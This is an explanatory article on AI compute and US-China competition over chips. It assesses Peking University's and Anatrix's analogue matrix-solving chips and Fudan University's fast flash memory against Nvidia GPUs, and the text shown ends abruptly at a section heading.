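# Chinese chip breakthroughs and the AI balance of power

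## What is AI compute, and why do states compete for it?

AI compute is the computing power available for training and running artificial intelligence models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how fully the developer uses them. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Training the largest models now takes more than 10^26 FLOPs. Nearly all of this work runs on AI accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks. The American company Nvidia sells most of them, and the United States restricts which ones China may buy.

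Chinese universities and companies regularly report new processors and memory devices that they say beat Nvidia's chips by factors of hundreds or thousands. If mass-produced, these devices could weaken American control of AI compute, which both governments treat as strategic. Whether they could depends on what an accelerator does and what else it needs to work.

### Inside an accelerator

A neural network is a series of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so one pass takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The outputs of a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once.

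Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit AI better than general-purpose processors do because they have many small cores working side by side, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2017 Nvidia added specialised matrix units called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one tick of the chip's clock, which comes to 64 multiplications, each with an addition.

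Halving the number of bits used to represent each number usually doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia lists a larger gain for its current Rubin GPU, from a peak of 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers to 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. A quoted speed therefore means little without the number format, and anyone who compares a new device with "an Nvidia chip" has to say which format the Nvidia chip was using.

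A chip's speed is often limited by how quickly data arrives from memory, because the parameters are stored outside the processor and have to travel to it. Accelerators rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and send it data through a very wide connection. Each Rubin has eight stacks, as Tom's Hardware reported at the launch, with 288 gigabytes of capacity and 19.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to Nvidia's current figures. Even at that bandwidth, the processor could perform about 400 operations in the time it takes to fetch a single 16-bit number, so a calculation that uses each number only once or twice leaves the processor idle nearly all the time.

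GPU computing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.32 years and memory bandwidth every 2.68 years. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall, and several of the Chinese devices are attempts to get around it.

AI compute also depends on the links between chips. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires far too much computation for one accelerator, so thousands share the job and constantly exchange partial results. A Rubin GPU can exchange data with the other 71 in its rack at 3 terabytes a second, and with the rest of the data centre at 0.45. Each step away from the processor cuts the flow six- or sevenfold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that scattering a job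 at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

### Process nodes and lithography

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as "5 nm", but the names stopped matching the size of any part of the chip long ago. On a 5 nm chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, neighbouring transistor gates sit roughly 50 nm apart. A newer node fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy for each operation.

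Lithography sets much of the pace. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating; chemical steps then turn the pattern into physical structures, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process, with a physical lower limit of 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older kind, uses light of 193 nm and reaches an aperture of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, with an aperture of 0.33 in most machines. With k₁ at its lower limit, the formula gives a half-pitch of about 36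 nm for DUV and 10 nm for EUV.

Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer into several passes. Every pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, which tends to lower the yield (the share of chips that work). China cannot buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers have had to rely on this method for their most advanced products.

The machines also limit how big a chip can be, since one exposure covers only about 26 by 33 mm. Nvidia's designs reached that limit, and since its Blackwell generation of 2024 the company has joined separate pieces of silicon into one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that smaller pieces also generally have better yields.

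### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters from data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the two main stages now used. Pretraining teaches a model the patterns in text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

In pretraining, the computer runs text through the network, compares the model's predictions with the words that really came next, and works backwards through the layers to see how each parameter should change. The forward pass costs two operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word): one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Hence the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*:

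training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 83 trillion tokens. The rule covers only pretraining, so it misses more of the training compute than it used to. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Developers have since moved a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data.

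Inference means running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes a third of the compute it takes in training, but the work continues for as long as the model is in use. Inference is also limited by how fast chips can fetch data from memory, a limit known as the memory wall. To generate one token for one user, the chips must fetch every parameter the model uses and do just one multiplication and one addition with each. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each fetch is shared among them. Better memory and links between chips can therefore raise a data centre's output even when its arithmetic speed barely improves. Jason Li of Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold.

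Using more compute for inference also produces better answers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute before stopping. Demand for tokens is rising too, and Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that it is growing much faster than supply.

Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Over the first half of the year, the company spent $8.9 billion on it. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A developer short of chips has to give up experiments or customers, and probably some of both.

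### How long does 10^26 FLOP take?

The useful compute of a training run is a product of four terms:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU can perform 4 × 10^15 operations a second, so their combined peak is 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 625,000 seconds, or just over a week.

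No real cluster reaches peak performance, because chips wait for data from one another, stand idle between stages of the calculation and lose time when a fault forces a restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40% of peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured 21% during steady running in a pretraining run on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. The answer for the 40,000 Rubins depends heavily on the share of peak and the number format assumed.

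| Number format and peak speed per chip | At full peak | At 40% | At 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 4 × 10^15 per second | 7 days | 18 days | 40 days |
| 8-bit, 17.5 × 10^15 per second | 1.7 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 4-bit "sparse", 50 × 10^15 per second | 14 hours | 1.4 days | 3.2 days |

The bottom row uses the largest speed on Nvidia's specification sheet, which is the wrong figure for training. Nvidia gives it for inference, and it is a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. Ordinary training does not produce zeros in the required pattern. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) corrects for this on Nvidia's earlier GB200 system by halving the advertised 16-bit speed before comparing any measurements with it. The 8-bit row is more realistic, though a cluster will struggle to reach the same share of a higher peak speed if the links between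 its chips are no faster. The estimates range from 14 hours to 40 days, a factor of almost 70, for the same set of chips.

Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, and a reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). At 18% of their 16-bit peak, the 40,000 Rubins would need over a year to match GPT-6 Astra's total.

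### What governments can count and withhold

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can take back a method once a laboratory publishes it or an employee carries it to a rival. But a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and a large cluster draws as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can make a reasonably good count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

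Governments can block sales, as the United States has done with advanced chips for China since 2022. Such bans work best when the buyer has no other supplier, which is the case at several points in the supply chain for accelerators.

| Layer | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States); Huawei (China) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) behind it; SMIC (China) |
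| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of EUV; ASML and Nikon (Japan) for advanced DUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) |

Nvidia alone has over 90% of data-centre GPU sales, according to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Only the top layer of the supply chain is mainly American, so Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cut off access to the other layers. Epoch AI found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of this chain, according to Stewart's (2026) summary in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

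Some advanced chips still reach China despite American export controls. Stewart also mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Companies can also design chips that fall just within the rules. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits. They also cite research suggesting that the controls pushed China towards making its own substitutes.

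Governments compete for compute because they expect AI to bring scientific, economic and military strength, and because compute is the ingredient they can most directly buy for themselves or deny to a rival. Countries other than the two largest powers are competing too. Nvidia is working with Japan's government and industry on a national AI facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Running at 18% of its peak 16-bit performance, the facility could complete 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

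### From a laboratory device to a working fleet

Building a better device in a laboratory, manufacturing a chip in a factory and operating a large fleet of chips are different achievements. A laboratory result concerns the peak speed of one sample, often on a single kind of calculation. By the training formula, even a single chip a thousand times as fast as a Rubin, able to do everything a Rubin does and to sustain 18% of its own peak speed, would need more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

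Manufacturing AI chips in quantity requires a design that a factory can repeat across whole wafers with enough of the chips working, along with suitable memory and software. A fleet needs tens of thousands of chips equipped this way, plus electricity, networks and engineers who can keep actual performance from falling far below the chips' theoretical peak.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the record computing power of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. National totals can mislead because chips spread over many owners can't all be used for one training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI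 compute in 2025, and they built many of the world's leading models with it.

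## Could Peking University's analogue chip speed up AI training?

In October 2025, researchers at Peking University described a device that solves matrix equations with electrical currents instead of binary arithmetic. The press presented it as a chip that might be 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's, and the university posted one such story, *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), on its own site. A year later Anatrix, a company that builds on the group's work, announced a test chip and listed training large AI models among its uses.

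The device is an analogue computer, which represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltages. It also computes in memory, meaning the array that stores a matrix also does the arithmetic on it, so the matrix doesn't have to be moved to a processor. This directly addresses the memory wall, but the device specialises in matrix inversion, which AI training seldom uses.

### Multiplying and inverting with a grid of resistors

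The basic component is a cell of resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a value as an electrical resistance and keeps it without power. Engineers prefer to work with conductance, the inverse of resistance, because Ohm's law then becomes a multiplication:

current = conductance × voltage

Suppose a cell sits at every crossing of a grid of wires. The input voltages go onto the columns, and each cell passes a current into its row. Kirchhoff's current law says that currents flowing into the same wire add up, so the total on row i is

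Iᵢ = Gᵢ₁V₁ + Gᵢ₂V₂ + … + GᵢₙVₙ

This is the same weighted sum that a neural network layer computes. If the first row has conductances 2 and 1, the second row has 1 and 3, and the column voltages are 1 and 2, then the row currents are 4 and 7. All the rows produce their totals at the same time. Conductance can't be negative, so designers represent a signed number as the difference between the conductances of two cells.

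Solving a matrix equation, Ax = b, is the reverse problem. The matrix A and the result b are known, and the task is to find x, such as the voltages that would give currents of 4 and 7. A digital chip usually eliminates the unknowns one after another. This takes roughly N³/3 multiplications for N unknowns, so doubling the number of unknowns requires about eight times as many multiplications.

The same grid can solve the equation if amplifiers connect its rows back to its columns, as Sun and Ielmini explain in *Tutorial* (2022). (Zhong Sun leads the Peking University group.) The circuit feeds b into the rows with the opposite sign. If the currents on a row don't cancel, that row's amplifier magnifies the imbalance and raises or lowers the voltage on the column it connects to. This changes the currents on every row, and the voltages keep shifting until all the rows balance. Then Ax − b = 0,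 and the column voltages are the solution, here 1 and 2.

"One step" therefore means that the circuit settles once, without a programmed sequence of operations. Settling still takes time, which depends on the speed of the amplifiers and on the smallest eigenvalue of the (scaled) matrix, a measure of the matrix's response in its weakest direction. In two 10 × 10 examples from Sun and Ielmini, the circuit settles in 1.6 and 4.2 microseconds. With some matrices the simple circuit never settles, because the feedback drives the voltages away from balance. A variant with two arrays avoids this but needs more hardware.

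### Getting 24 bits from 3-bit cells

Analogue computing has long had a reputation for being fast but inaccurate. Cells miss their intended conductance, circuits add noise, and inverting a matrix can magnify both errors. One remedy is to compute a rough answer and then correct it. At IBM, Le Gallo, Sebastian and colleagues did this with phase-change memory, another kind of resistive cell, in *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2018). They solved a system of 5,000 equations using 998,752 cells, while a digital computer calculated the corrections.

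Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, published in *Nature Electronics*, moved the precise multiplication into analogue arrays too. They also replaced IBM's rough solver, which itself needed many multiplications, with the one-step feedback circuit. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The feedback circuit solves the equation roughly, using only the leading three bits of each number in A.
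2. Other arrays multiply the full-precision A by this rough answer.
3. The system subtracts the product from b. What remains is the residual, the part of b that the answer fails to explain.
4. The feedback circuit solves for the residual, and the system adds the result to the answer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the residual is small enough.

The equation 3.7x = 10 shows why this works. Suppose the rough circuit can only store 4 in place of 3.7. The first answer is 10/4 = 2.5. Multiplying precisely gives 3.7 × 2.5 = 9.25, which leaves a residual of 0.75. The rough circuit turns that into a correction of 0.75/4 = 0.1875, so the answer becomes 2.6875. One more round gives 2.7016, against a true value of 2.7027. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 3.7/4 = 0.075. If the stored matrix is too far from the real one, this factor exceeds 1 in magnitude and the answers get worse.

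The precise multiplication relies on bit-slicing. Each cell has eight conductance levels, enough for one 3-bit digit, so a 24-bit number needs eight digits in eight arrays. The arrays multiply separately, and the system shifts and adds their results as in long multiplication. This works because (A₀ + A₁)x equals A₀x + A₁x. Inversion can't be split up this way, so the feedback circuit that performs it has to stay low-precision.

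The cells were made with a commercial 40 nm process. The inverting array was 8 × 8 and was on a circuit board with separate amplifiers and converters. A 1-megabit chip did the precise multiplications, and a personal computer controlled both. In a first test on a 4 × 4 matrix, the rough solutions were off by 18.6% on average, a precision of about 2.4 bits. In a test on a 4 × 4 matrix of 24-bit numbers, the result gained about three bits of precision per cycle and reached full precision after nine cycles.

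For the largest test, Zuo and colleagues split a 16 × 16 matrix into 4 × 4 blocks and solved for its inverse one column at a time. After ten cycles the relative errors were around one in ten million, comparable to the 32-bit arithmetic of a digital processor. Analogue inversion had been stuck at errors of around one per cent, and the paper's solid achievement is removing that limit with cells that can each hold only eight distinct values.

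### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

The speed claim has a weaker basis. Zuo and colleagues measured circuit settling times of about 120 nanoseconds for a rough 4 × 4 matrix inversion and 60 nanoseconds for a multiplication. They took these timings with an amplifier that has about 30 times the bandwidth of the one on their main board, so the speed and precision results come from different set-ups. They then divided the number of operations a digital processor would need for the same problems by the solution time, and extrapolated to matrices up to 128 wide. Every analogue curve in the resulting charts is labelled "projected".

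| Step in the comparison | Basis |
|---|---|
| 120 ns per rough inversion, 60 ns per multiplication | Measured on 4 × 4 matrices |
| Inverting arrays 32 wide | Assumed; the largest one built was 8 wide |
| About 10 times the digital throughput on a 128-wide matrix | Projected from the two rows above |
| Roughly 10 times more, from a single array 128 wide | Assumed |
| Another 4 times, from circuits that settle in 20 and 10 ns | Assumed |

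Multiplied together, these rounded gains come to about 400, and Zuo and colleagues put the best case at up to three orders of magnitude.

The "GPU" in the throughput chart is also a single GPU core. Zuo and colleagues divide the GPU's performance by its number of cores, reasoning that throughput rises in proportion to core count. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 has 16,896 such cores, so a solver 1,000 times as fast as one core would have about a seventeenth of the whole GPU's throughput.

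A manufacturer could also put many analogue solvers on one chip. How many would fit depends mostly on the converters between analogue and digital signals, which take up most of the solver's area. Energy efficiency is a fairer comparison because dividing by the number of cores doesn't affect it. The projected advantage in energy efficiency is three- to fivefold for a 128-wide matrix and nearly a hundredfold in the best case.

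### Why training seldom inverts a matrix

For each layer of a network, training performs three matrix multiplications that take about the same amount of computation, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. One of the backward multiplications multiplies the errors by the weights to carry the errors back to the previous layer. The other multiplies the errors by the layer's inputs to get the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the total error. An optimiser then uses the gradient to change the weights slightly. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of each weight's change according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. None of these steps requires solving a matrix equation.

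Anatrix argues that inversion is nonetheless close to training. In a feature by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *让矩阵归模拟，让逻辑归数字！这家中国团队重新定义了计算机* (2026), it reasons that inference computes a result from known weights, while training has to find the weights from known inputs and outputs. This is right for a single linear layer, where the weights with the smallest squared error solve a matrix equation. But a deep network has nonlinear steps between its layers, so no single matrix equation gives its weights.

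Inversion does come into second-order training, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope:

new weights = old weights − step size × H⁻¹ × gradient

The matrix H describes how quickly the gradient changes. In a toy model with two weights, a and b, and an error of 50a² + ½b², the gradient is 100a in the a direction and b in the b direction. A step size of 0.01 brings a to zero in one step but shrinks b by only 1%, so b is still at 37% of its original value after 100 steps. With a step size above 0.02, a would overshoot zero by more each time. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ divides each part by its own curvature, 100 for a and 1 for b, so with a step size of 1 the method reaches the minimum immediately.

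H is too large to use in full because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, it would contain 10^18 numbers. Practical optimisers therefore use much smaller substitutes. Shampoo keeps two fairly small matrices for each layer and computes their inverse roots, SOAP builds on Shampoo with a set of eigenvectors that it keeps updating, and Muon achieves a related effect using only matrix multiplications. None of these calculations is simply Ax = b, so a chip that solves Ax = b would need extra steps or a different optimiser to be useful.

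These methods already work on ordinary chips, so developers don't have to wait for analogue hardware to benefit from them. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that all three were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that SOAP and Muon also consistently beat AdamW on multi-billion-parameter models trained on trillions of tokens.

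### How much could faster inversion save?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share p of the run time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If inversion took 5% of a training run, a chip that did it 1,000 times as fast would cut the run to 95.005% of its former time, a saving of just under 5%. An infinitely fast chip would save exactly 5%.

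The share varies a lot with the optimiser and the software. *Dion3* (2026) optimistically estimates that Muon's special step takes about 2% of the training time of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. In another set-up, it takes 17%. A well-engineered version of Shampoo adds at most 10% to the time each step takes with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, while *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) puts the increase at 50 to 75% for simpler versions. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) found that each SOAP step took 2.3 times as long as an AdamW step on a model of 760 million parameters. The table below generously assumes that an analogue chip could take over all of this extra work.

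| Case | Share of run time | Speed-up if that share ran 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, Kimi K2 | 2% | 1.02 |
| Illustration above | 5% | 1.05 |
| Shampoo, well engineered | 9% | 1.10 |
| Muon, another set-up | 17% | 1.20 |
| SOAP, 760 million parameters | 57% | 2.3 |

Even the bottom row overstates the benefit, because the 2.3-fold gain only makes SOAP's steps as fast as AdamW's. Software can do nearly the same. The modified SOAP in that paper took 17% longer per step than AdamW and kept nearly all of SOAP's advantage in quality. *DASH* (2026) made Shampoo's optimiser step run up to five times as fast on existing GPUs.

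Amdahl's law assumes that the workload stays the same, but fast matrix inversion might let developers adopt a training method that requires far too much computation today. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu and Kakade, 2025) tested one such method, Gauss-Newton, which uses much fuller information about curvature, on models of up to 150 million parameters. It needed 5.4 times fewer iterations than SOAP and Muon, and a version that treated each layer separately did almost as well. If hardware made these iterations as fast as ordinary ones, and if the gain held for models thousands of times larger, training would be substantially faster.

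The analogue arrays are far too small for this. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix is a million numbers wide. Shampoo uses much smaller matrices instead, but even these are 1,024 or 2,048 wide in the *DASH* experiments. Splitting a 1,024-wide matrix among 32-wide arrays takes 243 small inversions and 2,586 small multiplications per correction cycle, according to Zuo and colleagues' formulas.

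At 120 nanoseconds each, the inversions alone would take 29 microseconds per cycle. With ten cycles for each of a gradient's 1,024 columns, one inverting array would take 0.3 seconds. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak 32-bit speed would need about half a millisecond for the same work. Lower precision might be good enough for an optimiser and would cut the number of cycles, but matching the GPU would still take a few hundred arrays working in parallel.

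### Anatrix's AX100

Zuo and colleagues wrote that larger inverting arrays would need a dedicated chip, and Anatrix has now built one. In *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang Gailun (2026) dates the tape-out of the company's AX100 to October 2026. Tape-out strictly means sending a design to the factory, but here it must include the first samples, since the company has tested them. A solve takes less than 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts, so it uses at most about 8 billionths of a joule.

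Putting the whole solver on one chip within about a year of the paper is real progress, and the result matches the company's simulations. But the report omits the array's size and the answer's precision, and without them nobody can convert 100 nanoseconds into a speed comparable with a GPU's. It also omits the time needed to write a new matrix into the cells.

Anatrix tested AI training on an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct data, and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both were small, with 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters respectively. The resources needed to update the parameters fell by 92% for the autoencoder and 56% for the Transformer. Zhang Gailun and Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) both attribute these savings to the second-order method tested with the chip. A GPU running the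 same method would also need fewer updates, so we can't determine from these figures what the AX100 itself contributed.

In an earlier paper, *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) from the Peking University group measured the gains from the training method and the hardware separately. They trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten letters, and the second-order method needed 26% fewer passes through the data than a simple first-order optimiser with momentum, and 61% fewer than Adam. On a larger task, their system had 5.88 times the throughput and 6.9 times the energy efficiency of digital processors using the same method, which are useful gains but far below 1,000-fold.

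The fall from 92% to 56% between Anatrix's two models also matters, because small autoencoders have long been a favourable test for second-order training, whereas frontier language models are Transformers. The Transformer in the test has 2.72 million parameters, and Kimi K2 has about 370,000 times as many. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training the test model takes about 9 × 10^14 FLOP, which a single Rubin GPU could perform in a quarter of a second at its 16-bit peak. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is around 100 billion times larger.

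Anatrix's other tests look closer to a practical use because the matrices are small and a short delay is valuable in itself. A mobile base station has to invert matrices constantly to separate users' signals, and a robot has to solve equations quickly to control its movements. In the company's evaluation, the chip had 20 to 207 times the throughput of existing digital chips on 128 × 128 matrices from wireless communication. The company also reports that motion control and planning ran 150 to 500% faster.

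### Analogue multiplication may matter more for AI

Most companies that make analogue AI chips have chosen multiplication over inversion. Multiplication is the better target for AI because it is most of the work in both training and inference, and an array that holds the weights permanently doesn't need to fetch them from memory for every token. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review that Zhong Sun co-wrote, identifies inference as the main target for in-memory computing because inference at scale can account for over 90% of a model's energy and cost.

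Commercial analogue chips are starting to appear. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the EN100, from the American company EnCharge, aims for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre implies about 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, although this includes power for cooling and networks, while the EnCharge figure covers only a small module. Analogue chips can also be made in older factories. The Peking University cells were made with a 40 nm process, which needs no EUV machine, so controls on advanced chipmaking equipment would do little to stop their production.

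Training is harder for analogue chips than inference because the weights keep changing. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies of analogue training have used models with a few million parameters at most. Wu and colleagues trained models with up to 123 million parameters in simulations based on measurements of real memory cells, but these were still somewhat worse than digital models of the same size.

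To get that far, they left the multiplication that produces the gradient, one of three, to digital hardware. A gradient is often a small difference between large numbers. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can wipe it out. With a third of the multiplications still digital, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of three, however fast the analogue arrays become.

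Rewriting the cells is also a problem. A single weight update is often smaller than the smallest change a cell can make, so Wu and colleagues collect updates in a digital buffer until they add up to at least one pulse. The same pulse can also change a cell by different amounts, depending on the cell's current state and the direction of the change. Checking every write would improve accuracy but take more time and energy, and repeated writing wears the cells out. An inversion chip would have the same drawbacks during training, because the curvature matrix changes as the model learns.

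Even with fixed weights, conductances drift over time and vary from chip to chip. Ulmann and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to train or fine-tune a model on the analogue system that will run it, rather than just copy over a trained one. The signals between layers usually have to be converted to digital and back to analogue, which can use more energy and chip area than the analogue arithmetic. The review calls this the "ADC wall", after the analogue-to-digital converters. It is less of a problem for inversion, because the rough solves need only about 4 to 8 bits from the converters.

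Inversion requires smaller resistive arrays than multiplication, for which arrays are commonly around 256 × 256. The feedback circuit used for inversion has to switch on all its rows and columns at once, which produces large currents, and it amplifies electrical noise as it settles. Zuo and colleagues therefore expect arrays of 32 to 64 rows to be realistic. A memristor chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University, which uses analogue feedback to divide networks into two groups, has reached 96 connected variables, according to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026). The fastest result reported for the design, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

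Multiplication arrays can work in parallel, so their obstacle is the number of cells required. Kimi K2 would fill about a million of the Peking University group's 1-megabit chips even with one cell per weight, which is too few to represent either signed or precise numbers.

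## Would faster non-volatile memory remove AI's memory bottleneck?

Analogue arrays are one way around the memory wall, but Zhou Peng, Liu Chunsen and their group at Fudan University in Shanghai are trying to improve the memory itself. In April 2025 they announced PoX, a flash memory cell that takes 400 picoseconds (0.4 billionths of a second) to write. Flash is non-volatile, so it keeps its data without power, but it normally takes microseconds or longer to write. In October 2025 the group followed PoX with a small working chip, and in July 2026 with a cell that stores a bit as a single electron.

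PoX's record is for writing to one cell. AI systems mostly read from memory when they generate text, and a large model must read hundreds of billions of bits for every token, so faster writing would not speed this up much. Memory like Fudan's could still help AI if engineers can make it dense and build it directly on top of processors, but the group's chip holds only 128 bytes.

### How flash stores a bit, and why writing is slow

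A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps charge. The voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current can flow through its channel. The trapping layer lies between the gate and the channel, with an insulator on each side. Electrons in this layer partly cancel the gate's effect, which raises the threshold voltage at which the cell starts to conduct. To read the cell, the chip applies a gate voltage between the "full" and "empty" thresholds and checks whether current flows.

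Writing means getting charge through an insulator that must then hold it for years. One method, tunnelling, uses a strong electric field to pull a trickle of electrons through the barrier. Another, hot-carrier injection, accelerates electrons along the channel until some have enough energy to jump over it. In both cases, the time needed depends on how much current reaches the trapping layer:

write time = capacitance × change in threshold voltage / injection current

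A thinner insulator lets more current in but also lets the stored charge leak out, while a higher voltage wears the insulator out sooner. Yu and colleagues (2023) call this the "speed-retention-endurance" dilemma in *Simultaneously ultrafast and robust two-dimensional flash memory devices*. Working memory (DRAM) avoids it by charging a tiny capacitor through a switched-on transistor instead of through an insulator. This takes nanoseconds, but the charge soon leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it.

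### What PoX achieved

*Subnanosecond flash memory enabled by 2D-enhanced hot-carrier injection* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flash memory that replaces the silicon channel with graphene, a form of carbon that can be a single atom thick. A very thin channel changes the electric field along its length so that charges gain energy more effectively, and charges in graphene lose less energy to collisions. The injection current is therefore orders of magnitude higher than in silicon, and the write time falls in proportion.

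In the fastest test, a 5-volt pulse of 400 picoseconds shifted the threshold voltage by 0.78 volts. A one-nanosecond pulse shifted it by 1.8 volts. The test equipment may have limited the measured speed, since its pulses took 159 picoseconds to rise.

Xiang and colleagues also concluded that flash can be faster than SRAM, the memory inside processors, but only "with the same channel length". They compared it with SRAM only down to the 0.18-micrometre generation, from around 1999, because their own shortest channel was 0.2 micrometres. The comparison doesn't show that PoX is faster than the SRAM in a current processor.

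The cells were also far from being a product. Xiang and colleagues peeled the graphene and its insulator from crystals and placed the flakes by hand, which made the devices vary. They tested 18 devices with slower, 20-nanosecond pulses because testing every device at sub-nanosecond speeds was impractical. They extrapolated the ten-year data retention figure from measurements lasting up to about 17 hours.

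A graphene memory channel also never fully switches off. The fastest PoX cell carried less than five times as much current when on as when off. If 256 such cells shared a wire, as cells in a memory array do, the 255 meant to be off would together carry more than 50 times the current of the one being read. A version with a tungsten diselenide channel reached an on/off ratio of 1,000 and a write time of one nanosecond, but erasing it took 18.5 volts and 20 nanoseconds.

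### 2.5 billion writes a second, for two milliseconds

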